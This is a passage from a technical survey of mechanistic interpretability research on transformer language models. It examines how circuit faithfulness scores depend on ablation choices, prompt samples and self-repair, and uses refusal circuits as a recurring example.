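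They call this an accounting identity and do not count it as evidence of faithfulness. The parts would add up just as well in a model with random weights, since the calculation only splits a sum the model has already computed. It doesn't show what would happen if a component stopped working. The identity also credits each contribution to the last component that wrote it. Attention in layers 21 to 29, where the readers sit, directly supplied only 0.14 of a 0.68-nat margin, yet ablating twenty readers on fresh prompts lowered the margin by 0.74. When Gao and Gao ablated the seven largest direct contributors among the copiers, they expected to lose 0.3 to 0.5 nats but lost 0.16, with an error range that included zero.

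Gradient scores can also be made to add up to the same total at every layer. Arora and colleagues do this by treating the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers when they compute gradients. The total would stay constant even if the scores predicted the effect of an ablation badly, so the researchers also tested their circuits by ablating the original model.

### From 79 heads to 189

In their own test, Gao and Gao kept the heads they had named and replaced the output of every other head with its output on another prompt that used the same labels. They replaced outputs only at the final position, where the model gives its answer. The earlier positions ran normally, so the score covers how the model reads the stored examples but not how it stores them.

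Gao and Gao first identified 67 heads. Further screening brought the set to 79 of the model's 1,152 heads, and they estimate that these kept about 60 percent of the margin.

| Heads kept | Margin with rare-word labels | Margin with symbol labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| The 79 named heads | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| A random set of about the same size | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| None | 0.19 | −0.14 |

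Dividing the margins directly gives 59 percent for rare words and 49 percent for symbols. Subtracting the margin with no heads kept, as the formula for F requires, gives 51 percent for rare words and 59 percent for symbols. By either calculation, the named heads do far better than a random set, which does about as well as keeping no heads. Without the random set for comparison, a reader could not tell whether any 79 heads would have kept half the margin.

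Gao and Gao later tried meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and found another 110 heads that matter for them. With all 189 heads, the circuit alone had a margin of 2.40 nats for rare words and 1.44 for symbols, more than twice that of the intact model. A random set of 189 heads again kept almost none of the margin. The circuit's margin exceeds the intact model's because many of the heads still outside the circuit suppress the answer, and ablating them removes that suppression.

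Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, since ablating the leftover heads there no longer lowers the margin. This is reasonable for heads that support the answer, but it is a weaker claim than completeness as Wang and colleagues defined it, because heads that hold the margin down by a nat or more clearly matter to the behaviour. The unnamed heads in layers 0 to 19 also still contribute a little, and in a related experiment, ablating the MLP blocks outside the circuit lowered the margin by 1.1 nats with symbol labels. Gao and Gao did not compare the circuit with the model after damaging both in the same way.

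They claim less about minimality. No single reader or brake is necessary, and the largest loss from ablating any one head was 0.14 nats. They did not run the conditional test of whether a head becomes necessary once others are gone. Instead, they argue that the behaviour needs many heads. No head directly writes more than 0.2 nats, so a 1.3-nat answer needs at least seven, and in practice the model uses dozens. In Llama-3.2-3B, no single head in the upper layers moved the margin by more than 0.12 nats, but ablating 24 brakes together raised it by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads.

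Adding up the effects of ablating each head alone would have missed much of this. When Gao and Gao ablated the unnamed heads of layers 22 and 23 together, the margin for rare words fell by 0.36 nats, while the separate effects added up to a loss of just 0.01. Removing some of these heads alone had helped the answer, but it stopped helping once the others were gone.

### A shorter list in different units

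An explanation may list many heads partly because it uses heads as the unit. Arora and colleagues studied individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B as the model matched verbs to singular or plural subjects. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour. Both scores covered only MLP neurons, so they don't show how many attention heads the task needs.

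Circuit size depended on both the units chosen and the method used to rank them. Circuits built from the activations of neurons in the MLP block were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the block's output, where each number mixes many neurons. When components were ranked with integrated gradients, which averages the slope over several steps between two inputs, circuits of neurons had to be larger than circuits of features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split activations into more interpretable parts. Ranking with the RelP method closed this gap and took one backward pass instead of ten. A behaviour can therefore seem spread across many components because the researcher chose unsuitable units or ranked them poorly.

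A short description of verb agreement in neurons doesn't establish that refusal has one too, because verb agreement is a narrow task with one right answer. Even for verb agreement, the connections were much less sparse than the neurons, and Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80 percent faithfulness.

In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues kept neurons whose attribution reached 0.5 percent of the total score of the leading next tokens. This left 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand to explain how the model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin. In the 1/rank example, the same cut-off would keep 26 components, which make up 51 percent of the total.

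## How the choice of ablation changes the score

A circuit's score depends on how the experimenter ablated the model as well as on which components the circuit contains. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were identical. These differences can make the same circuit look excellent or poor.

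### Six choices

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation by six choices:

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Unit | layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, features |
| Node or edge | a component's whole output, or only what one later component reads from it |
| Replacement value | zero, random noise, an average, the value on another prompt |
| Token positions | every position, or only some |
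| Direction | corrupted values into a clean run, or clean values into a corrupted run |
| Set | the circuit, or its complement |

Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one component receives. A test that ablates only the nodes outside the circuit therefore keeps every connection that leaves a circuit component, including connections that aren't in the circuit. For the copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues, this kind of test gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher than a test that kept only the circuits' own edges.

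The score depends on which components are patched and whether they receive clean or corrupted values. To check whether a circuit is enough for the behaviour, the experimenter can run the clean prompt and corrupt the complement (everything outside the circuit), or run the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's clean values. With the restoring method, components outside the circuit can read the restored information from the residual stream and pass it on, so the circuit's score may include their contribution. Corrupting the complement's edges prevents this.

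### The 87 percent retested

Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect-object circuit kept 87 percent of the model's logit difference. They ablated whole heads by replacing their outputs with average values, and left each circuit head intact only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other settings.

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so the closest test of their hypothesis ablates edges and treats each position separately. When the ablated edges were given average values, the median score was well over 100 percent. An edge test keeps fewer connections than a node test, so its higher score suggests that some of the extra connections make the model favour the right name less. The score fell when Miller and colleagues replaced the average with values from a single sentence containing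 three unrelated names, although for edges the drop was not statistically significant. It also fell when they ablated at every position. They think that scores above 100 percent or below zero would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit, and might have led them to include different edges.

Smaller decisions also affected the score. It rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the averages, and it was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence.

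The order of averaging and dividing also changed the score. Suppose the model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 0.3. Dividing the averages gives 1.65/2.05, or 80 percent. Averaging the two ratios, 75 percent and 300 percent, gives 188 percent. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, but averaging the ratios gave the indirect-object circuit a substantially higher score.

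Scores also varied a lot from prompt to prompt. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average by overshooting on some prompts and failing on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. The worst case seems especially important for refusal, because an auditor cares about the harmful requests on which the explanation fails.

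The zero point can move as well. In a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays, average values left the fully ablated model right about a third of the time, as if it were guessing. Values from a prompt about another athlete brought it down to 0 percent, because that athlete always played a different sport. The circuit on its own also scored 0 percent with those values. (The researchers who found it only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this result does not refute them.)

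### When the correct circuit depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues tested whether one of these settings is right and the others are mistakes. They used toy transformers whose correct circuits are known because a compiler had translated short programs into their weights, with no training.

One program outputs, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w it gives 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5. In the compiled model, one edge runs from the input to an attention head, which uses it only to get each token's position. If the experimenter replaces the edge's value with zeros, the head loses the position, so the edge counts as part of the circuit. If the experimenter inserts the value from another prompt, nothing changes because the positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge does not count as part of the circuit under this test.

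Conmy and colleagues tested three search algorithms on toy models, and all three seemed to miss parts of the correct circuit. But the researchers had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, while the algorithms ablated with values from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. In the Mary and John sentence, ablating with zeros includes the components that decide a name should come next, while ablating with average values isolates the components that choose which name. A similar split probably exists for refusal. A component that keeps the model in the role of an assistant still works when values are swapped between harmful and harmless requests, but setting its values to zero removes it. Depending on the ablation, an F of 85 percent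 could cover refusal with or without such supporting components.

### A refusal circuit under soft and hard ablation

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on refusal. They used their library, CircuitKIT, to search Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for a refusal circuit, using 265 pairs of harmful and benign requests. The model should answer "No" to the harmful request and "Yes" to the benign one, so they measured the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes". The circuit contains 256 of the model's 364 attention heads and MLP blocks because the researchers decided in advance to keep 70 percent.

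The soft test runs the model on the harmful request and moves everything outside the circuit towards the values it takes on the benign request. The circuit recovered 85 percent of the gap in the endpoint between the two requests, while random circuits of the same size left the endpoint near its benign level.

In the hard test, the other 108 components output zero. The endpoint then fell to −1.55, below the full model's value on benign requests. F, which is 0 at the benign level and 1 at the harmful level, was −2.61. Seth and colleagues describe this as the truncated model preferring to comply. Their library can clip scores to the range from 0 to 1, which would have changed this score to 0. A reader would then have thought that the circuit produces no refusal on its own, and would have missed the reversal towards compliance.

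The reversal is weaker evidence about behaviour than it sounds. The endpoint compares only two words, and a model missing 108 components may be too damaged to write any useful reply. The result also comes from a single run on one small model. But it does show that the 85 percent depends on the other 108 components producing close to their normal output, so a developer would be wrong to take the soft score as evidence that the remaining components can refuse by themselves.

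The two tests also disagree on other tasks. Seth and colleagues searched for circuits in six model families on two tasks, one of them the Mary and John task. All 12 circuits scored at least 91 percent on the soft test, but their hard scores ranged from 24 to 100 percent. The choice of test can also change which search method looks best. In GPT-2 small, EAP-GP, a gradient method, scored 100 percent on the soft test and 22 percent on the hard one. CD-T scored 89 and 100 percent, although its 15 top-ranked components included none of the heads that Wang and colleagues identified.

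### Faithful circuits can be poor guides to pruning

If F identified the components that matter, we might expect to be able to delete the rest. Seth and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on yes-or-no reading questions. They ranked the heads and MLP blocks by ten methods, removed the lowest 30 percent under each ranking, and measured the remaining accuracy.

Methods with higher soft scores tended to produce worse pruned models. The rank correlation was −0.78, where −1 would mean exactly reversed rankings. Models pruned with EAP-IG, a widely used gradient method, kept 57 percent of the original accuracy, barely more than the 52 percent kept after random pruning. Models pruned with IBCircuit, which learns a mask over the components, kept 99 percent.

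Part of the reason may be that pruning sets components to zero, while the soft test leaves them with realistic values. Seth and colleagues found some support for this when they stored most of the model's weights at lower precision instead of removing components. Hard scores then predicted how much accuracy the model kept (a correlation of 0.73), but soft scores did not.

The −0.78 correlation comes from one model and one task, and in a larger set of experiments the sign changed between tasks. So a high soft score is not a reliable warning against pruning either. An auditor who wants to know whether refusal survives compression has to compress the model and measure refusal.

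### Other samples, other settings

A circuit also depends on the prompts used to find it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a finite sample, like a poll, and measures how much the estimate moves when the sample changes. The usual measure is the Jaccard index:

J = parts in both circuits / parts in at least one of them

J is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. Across three samples of prompts, the circuits of Seth and colleagues had an average J of 0.80 to 0.92. Some of this overlap is expected from the circuits' size alone, because each contains 70 percent of the components, and two random sets of that size would have a J of about 0.49/0.91, or 0.54.

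Circuits of edges are often less stable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 for each task and compared the edges found by EAP-IG with those found by a new method, CEAP. CEAP's circuits were more stable and about as faithful. Different sentence templates activated distinct circuits, and better sampling would not remove that variation.

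The analyst's settings can affect the resulting circuit much more than the sample does. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small with the Mary and John task, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of its edges. The combination of ablation method and corrupted prompt accounted for 79 percent of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size.

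Mahale then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, giving the part of the model responsible and how concentrated the circuit is. Two randomly chosen settings led to different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour came from a large circuit in the early layers, and the next most common was that it came from a small circuit in the late layers. Using the same evaluation metric reduced the disagreement only to 59 percent, and fixing the random choice of prompts made almost no difference.

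Some of this comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. A 10-edge circuit entirely inside a 200-edge circuit has a J of only 0.05 with it. But when Mahale compared circuits of equal size only by the layers they pointed to, 27 percent of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits of the same size disagreed 38 percent of the time, so the search's results are more consistent than chance.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges had the same function, whereas Mahale found that agreement in function was barely above chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and varied the input, while Mahale also varied the ablation. If the ablation partly defines the task, we should expect circuits found with different ablations to do different things. Mahale studied only one small model and one task, so the figures may not apply to refusal in a large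 model.

### Fixing the test in advance

A benchmark can remove some of this freedom. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues pair every prompt with a fixed corrupted prompt and use its values in every final test. They compute F at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them. The area under the resulting curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), and the area between the curve and 100 percent is the circuit-model distance (CMD), for which 0 is best.

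*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used MIB, recommends CPR for finding the components that help a model do a task and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm. CMD suits questions about completeness better because it penalises a circuit for leaving out components that work against the behaviour.

A shared test makes methods comparable, but it favours methods that resemble the test. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching of edges had a CMD of 0.03 when the search used values from the corrupted prompt, compared with 0.29 when it used averages. Random circuits scored 0.75. Mueller and colleagues had expected this advantage because the final test also uses corrupted-prompt values. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, they could check directly how often a method ranked a true edge above a false one. Searching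 with averages did slightly better there, at 0.78 against 0.73. Some of the gap in CMD therefore probably comes from matching the search to the test.

### Guarantees instead of samples

Another response is to look for circuits that provably do not depend on such choices. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that small changes to the set of prompts will not change which parts belong to the circuit. They repeatedly delete a random portion of the examples and rerun the search. A part is certified as in or out if the runs agree on it by more than a threshold τ, and otherwise the method abstains. If each example has probability p of deletion, the decision holds, with high statistical confidence, for up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions:

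r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. The method worked on two kinds of image model and on GPT-2 small, where the certified circuits had up to 80 percent fewer edges at equal or better accuracy.

Stable membership is a different property from completeness, and when components are redundant, selecting for stability can make an explanation less complete. Suppose components A and B supply most of the behaviour and can replace each other, and the search returns {A, C} half the time and {B, C} the other half. The method would certify C and abstain on both A and B, so the certified set would omit the two most important components. *CIRCUS* (2026) handles this case better. It counts how often each edge appears across different analysis settings and sorts the edges into core, contingent and noise, so a reader can at least see which parts appear only in some settings.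 Its experiments cover models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on short factual prompts.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, address the replacement value itself. They require the circuit to stay close to the model for every value v in a continuous range:

| circuit(x, with complement set to v) − model(x) | ≤ δ

The range contains every value the complement can take as the input varies over a region, such as all images within a small distance of a given one. No experiment could try them all, so Hadad and colleagues use a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output over a whole region. They give it two linked copies of the network, one to generate the replacement values and one to run the circuit.

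Circuits found with zeros or averages passed this stricter test only 33 to 63 percent of the time, depending on the dataset and the replacement value. The certified circuits always passed and were about the same size. The approach also fixes a problem with ordinary scores, which can get worse when the researcher adds a correct component. If a circuit works for every allowed value of the components outside it, it also works when some of them take their normal values, provided the range includes those values. Under suitable conditions on the range, adding components therefore never breaks the guarantee.

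The networks are tiny image models with between 8 and 72 components. The handwritten-digit model has 31 neurons and 10,479 parameters. For the largest network, a search took about 90 minutes, compared with a fraction of a second for the ordinary method. The average certified circuit kept 66 of that network's 72 components, and each circuit in this test explained the model's output on only three images. By contrast, Qwen3-8B has 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

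Even with a much faster verifier, someone would still have to choose the range. For refusal, it might cover the values that components take on benign requests, or it might extend to zero. Widening the range can never shrink the smallest certified circuit, and including zero would probably add to it the components that keep the model in the role of an assistant.

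## Self-repair after a component is removed

In every ablation described so far, the later layers recompute after the experimenter overwrites a component, and their new outputs sometimes make up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can make an important component look unimportant.

### Measuring the repair

The measure compares two numbers. One is the component's direct effect, or what its own output adds to a token's logit. The other is how far the logit actually moves when the experimenter ablates the component. If nothing else in the model reacts, the logit loses exactly the component's direct effect, so any difference comes from a reaction elsewhere. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

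self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct token. Ablating it changes its direct effect by −2.0, but the logit falls by only 0.5. Self-repair is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5, so the rest of the model offsets three quarters of the loss.

If the logit had fallen by 3.0, the result would be −1.0. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage, meaning that later components relied on the head's output and work worse without it. A result above 2.0 would mean the model predicts the token better without the head. Repair and breakage can happen together, and the measure gives only their sum. It is also of little use for heads that work entirely through later components, since those heads have no direct effect.

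### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind, on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output with its output from other prompts, and recorded the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

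"The Hydra Effect" reports that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone. The researchers had expected at least as much damage, since the ablation might also break later layers. In the cases they traced, a single later attention layer increased its contribution while the other attention layers barely changed. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the logit of the model's top token, lowered it less after the ablation.

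The amount of repair depended on the depth of the ablated layer. Early layers had almost no direct effect to replace. For ablations at middle layers, the two reactions together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Compensation tracked the lost direct effect most closely at layer 23, where a straight-line fit explained 92 percent of the variance. Past layer 13, the slope of this fit was always below 1, so the repair was incomplete on average. With depth, the repair also came less from later attention layers and more from MLP layers. At layer 23, nearly all of it came from MLP layers that suppressed the logit less than before the ablation.

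Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small developed its backup heads because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B also self-repairs but was trained without dropout, so its self-repair must have another cause. McGrath and colleagues found this puzzling, because a model in normal use never loses a layer. They conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components and so rewards robustness.

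### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on The Pile, a large text collection also used to train the Pythia models. They tested several Pythia and GPT-2 models on 1 million tokens each, and Llama-7B on fewer. Because most heads matter on only a few tokens, Rushing and Nanda averaged the repair that followed each head's ablation over the 2 percent of tokens where that head's direct effect was largest.

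Many heads in the later layers showed repair, which was again incomplete on average. The amount varied widely, even for the same head, which could go almost unrepaired on one token while the repair exceeded its direct effect on another. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the direct effect did not predict the loss. Rushing and Nanda had hoped that ablating heads would give cleaner results than ablating layers, but it did not. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism and described two that contribute to it.

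The first involves no change in any head or neuron. Just before the unembedding step, the model divides the residual stream by a scale S that grows with the length of the vector. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, because the head's output tends to point the same way as the outputs of other components. The new scale S′ is then smaller, and dividing by it enlarges everything that remains. For a head with nothing after it except this normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

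change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the logit is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The measured repair is 0.19, or 38 percent of the head's direct effect, although every other component behaved exactly as before.

The replacement value affects the result. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91 percent of the selected tokens when the head's output was replaced with values from other text, on 99 percent with averages and on all of them with zeros. For another head, zeros could raise the logit of a token that the head had been supporting. Rushing and Nanda therefore suggest avoiding zeros or holding S fixed during the ablation.

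Across models, normalisation offset about 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Many of the ratios for single tokens were extreme, so Rushing and Nanda limited each one to between 0 and 100 percent. They treat the average as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise estimate. They sometimes describe this average as a share of self-repair, though the calculation divides by the direct effect.

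The second mechanism involves neurons that counteract a head's output. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a combined contribution of 0.3x. When the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the measure counts the other 0.7x as repair.

A few neurons produced much of this self-repair. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in its last MLP block, and the strongest repairer among them offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. But the strongest neurons differed from prompt to prompt. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16 percent of tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40 percent of the neurons in the block shift a little after an ablation, with most of these shifts cancelling out. A short list of neurons can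 therefore account for the whole repair while omitting many of the neurons that changed.

### The same score from a backup and from an opponent

In the earlier example, a head adds 2.0 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5. An idle backup might have started adding 1.5 once the head was gone, or a later component that had been subtracting 1.5 might have stopped. The second case is not really repair, a distinction McGrath and colleagues make with a toy model.

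| | Idle backup | Standing opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Logit in the intact model | 2.0 + 0 = 2.0 | 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Logit with the head ablated | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Fall in the logit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Self-repair | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| F for the head alone | 100% | 400% |
| N for the head alone | 25% | 100% |

The self-repair score is 1.5 in both columns, but the two models would respond very differently to losing the head. If the behaviour were refusal, the model with the backup would keep three quarters of its refusal signal, and the model with the opponent would keep none. In the model with the backup, a circuit containing only the head is also badly incomplete, as measured by N. In the model with the opponent, N is perfect, and F indicates that something outside the circuit works against it.

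### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what researchers have called self-repair is the loss of opposition that was already present in the intact model. They propose that some later components oppose a signal in proportion to its strength, so an ablation that removes the signal also removes the opposition. A single deletion gives only one data point, which can't settle the matter, so they varied the signal's strength in steps.

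In their task, a model judges whether a factual statement is true or false. Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the asserted fact. They measure a margin, the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus that of the words for the wrong one. In each of four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B), they found a "core" of one or two neurons that accounts for 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the verdict.

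The dose λ says how much of the core's signal is present. If a core neuron has the value a on a statement and a′ on its partner, then

value at dose λ = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

With a = 5 and a′ = 1, this is 3 + 2λ. At λ = +1 the neuron has its normal value, 5. At λ = 0 it has the midpoint value, 3, which does not shift the output towards either verdict. At λ = −1 it has the partner's value, 1, which shifts the output towards the wrong verdict as strongly as the normal value shifts it towards the right one.

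Ordinary ablations also have a dose on this scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Setting the neuron to zero means 3 + 2λ = 0, so λ = −1.5. This overshoots the partner's value, so it does more than remove the signal. If the neuron's average over all statements is 3, mean ablation gives a dose of 0 for this pair. But for a pair with values 3.5 and 3.1, the same average gives a dose of −1.5. Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation reached doses of magnitude 5.1. Differences in dose might partly explain why ablation methods give the same circuit different scores, but the researchers did not test this.

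At each dose, they measured how much a later component contributes to the verdict. They replaced its output with its value on the partner statement, computed with the partner's core at the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. This fall is the contribution E. It is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. Their law is a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

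The term "own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal. The slope γ measures how strongly the component follows the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a relay if its slope is positive and a counterweight if its slope is negative.

One neuron in the Mistral model has an own value of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. According to the law, it contributes −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 when the core's signal is removed, and about 0 when the core has its partner's value. The measured averages in the first and last cases were −0.76 and +0.04. A researcher who removed the core's signal would see the neuron's contribution rise by about 0.4 and might report that it had compensated, although its contribution would still favour the wrong verdict.

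### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues chose the components to test from the weights alone, looking for neurons and parts of attention heads whose output makes words such as "true", "lie" or "wrong" more or less likely. Of these, 81 come after the core and can react to it. They count 68 of the 81 as following the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the significance threshold.

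The figure of 68 out of 81 counts the fitted lines whose slope reliably differed from zero, which does not show that the responses are linear. In the simplest version of the fit, two of the 68 lines explained less than 10 percent of the variation in their component's response.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted a straight line to each component's contributions at λ = +1, 0 and −1, then tested it on held-back doses of +½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. This is a fairly easy test, because the new doses lie between the old ones, where any smooth curve would do well. Joining neighbouring measurements cut the squared error to about a quarter of the line's, and a quadratic curve cut it to about a sixth, so the responses bend slightly. They level off beyond λ = −1, so the linear law is an approximation for the normal range of the core's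 values.

The half doses are still useful because they can reveal a component that switches on abruptly. Suppose a component contributes 0 in the intact model and 0.3 once the core's signal is gone. If it follows the law, it contributes 0.15 at the half dose. A switch would contribute either 0 or 0.3. The measured responses look gradual, which counts against a switch with one fixed threshold. But the held-out test averaged over 478 to 598 pairs of statements per model, and switches that flip at different doses on different statements could also look gradual on average.

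Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, with two of the three name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five backup heads. A negative name mover had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two other backup heads barely reacted. The last head, the second negative name mover, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the experimenters also controlled the first negative name mover.

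Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether normalisation could explain their results. It accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the change in a component's contribution, and at most 0.6 percent within the normal range of doses. The audit covered one strongly responding neuron in each of three models, with 50 pairs per model. This finding does not contradict the 30 percent that Rushing and Nanda reported, because Rushing and Nanda divided by a different quantity and used a different intervention. Deleting a component's output tends to shorten the residual stream, but swapping in the partner's value does not necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result does not carry over to deletion.

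### Recruited by damage or released by it

The best evidence for standing opposition comes from intact models. In each of the four models, the later component that Ahmad and colleagues feature most prominently opposed the right verdict before any intervention, so it was not an inactive backup. Similarly, many of Rushing and Nanda's top repairing neurons lowered the right token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation.

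Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found opposition on a larger scale, between neighbouring layers. They compared what these layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with a typical cosine similarity of −0.15 to −0.3. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they reduced it, the opposition weakened almost in proportion. GPT-2 did not show this pattern between whole layers. Since Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in GPT-2 as well, opposition between neighbouring layers can't be the only source of self-repair.

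When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's contribution completely, the next layer often began to write in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the model. Release alone doesn't explain this, because a layer that had only stopped opposing that output would not start writing in its direction. The researchers suggest that a separate form of self-repair may be involved, and warn that such a large change puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. The later attention layer in Chinchilla 7B that increased its contribution also looks more like a recruit, although a layer's contribution is the sum of many heads, and some of them may only have stopped opposing.

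Some of the counterweights are ambiguous too. One part of an attention head in the Mistral model has an own value of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08. It supports the right verdict by 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.30 once the core's signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues would say that the ablation released 0.08 of opposition, but the component could also be described as gradually taking over a little of the core's role. Both descriptions fit the same line, so measuring the line can't show which is right.

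Ahmad and colleagues used the weights to compare the direction in which the core writes with the directions that each later component reads. Closer alignment was associated with a larger slope in all four models (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). This shows that the connection exists before any ablation, but it doesn't rule out a backup that switches on when the core fails, because such a backup would also have to be connected to the core in some way. The alignment also doesn't predict the sign of the slope.

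A clear counterexample to the theory would be a component with almost no link to the core in the intact model that becomes active only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues say that their results do not rule one out. They also chose components by their vocabulary, so they could have missed one. It seems safe to conclude that part of what deletion studies reported as repair is released opposition, but it is still unknown whether this accounts for nearly all of it.

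This question has barely been studied for refusal. The dose experiments cover only true-or-false verdicts and the choice between two names, both read from a single token, and do not test generated text. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that when refusal partly survives removal of the refusal direction, the removal has released standing counterweights, but they have not measured this. They did find the same responses in the base versions of their four models, before instruction training. Models learn much of their refusal behaviour after the base stage, so that behaviour may not have the same kind of counterweights.

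A dose experiment on refusal seems feasible, since matched harmful and harmless requests would supply the two values for each component. Choosing the core would be harder, because nobody has found a source of refusal as compact as the one or two neurons that carry more than half of the true-or-false verdict. In the models with two core neurons, changing both together produced a larger reaction than changing either one, and when the changes were small, the reaction exceeded the sum of the two separate reactions. If refusal works similarly, changing its components one at a time could make the reaction look much smaller than it is.

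### Why single effects do not add up

Self-repair also means that the effects of single ablations don't add up to the effect of ablating the components together. In the example with the idle backup, ablating the head alone lowers the logit by 0.5 and ablating the backup alone does nothing, so the separate effects add up to a decrease of 0.5. Ablating both lowers the logit by 2.0. In the example with the standing opponent, ablating the head alone lowers the logit by 0.5, while ablating the opponent alone raises it by 1.5, from 0.5 to 2.0. The separate effects add up to an increase of 1.0, but ablating both lowers the logit by 0.5.

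In both cases, the sum of the individual effects is 1.5 less than the joint effect, which equals the amount of self-repair. Ablating only the later component distinguishes the cases, because this strengthens the behaviour if the component is an opponent and has no effect if it is a backup.

The shortfall of 1.5 is the interaction between the two components. In a larger set, every pair and every larger group of components adds its own interaction term. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* and measure the terms in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts for the Mary and John task. Corrupting one name mover head in an otherwise clean run lowered the score by only 0.29, which ranked it 12th among the heads. Restoring the same head in a corrupted run raised the score by 2.58, more than restoring any other head did. Most studies rank components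 by corrupting them in a clean run.

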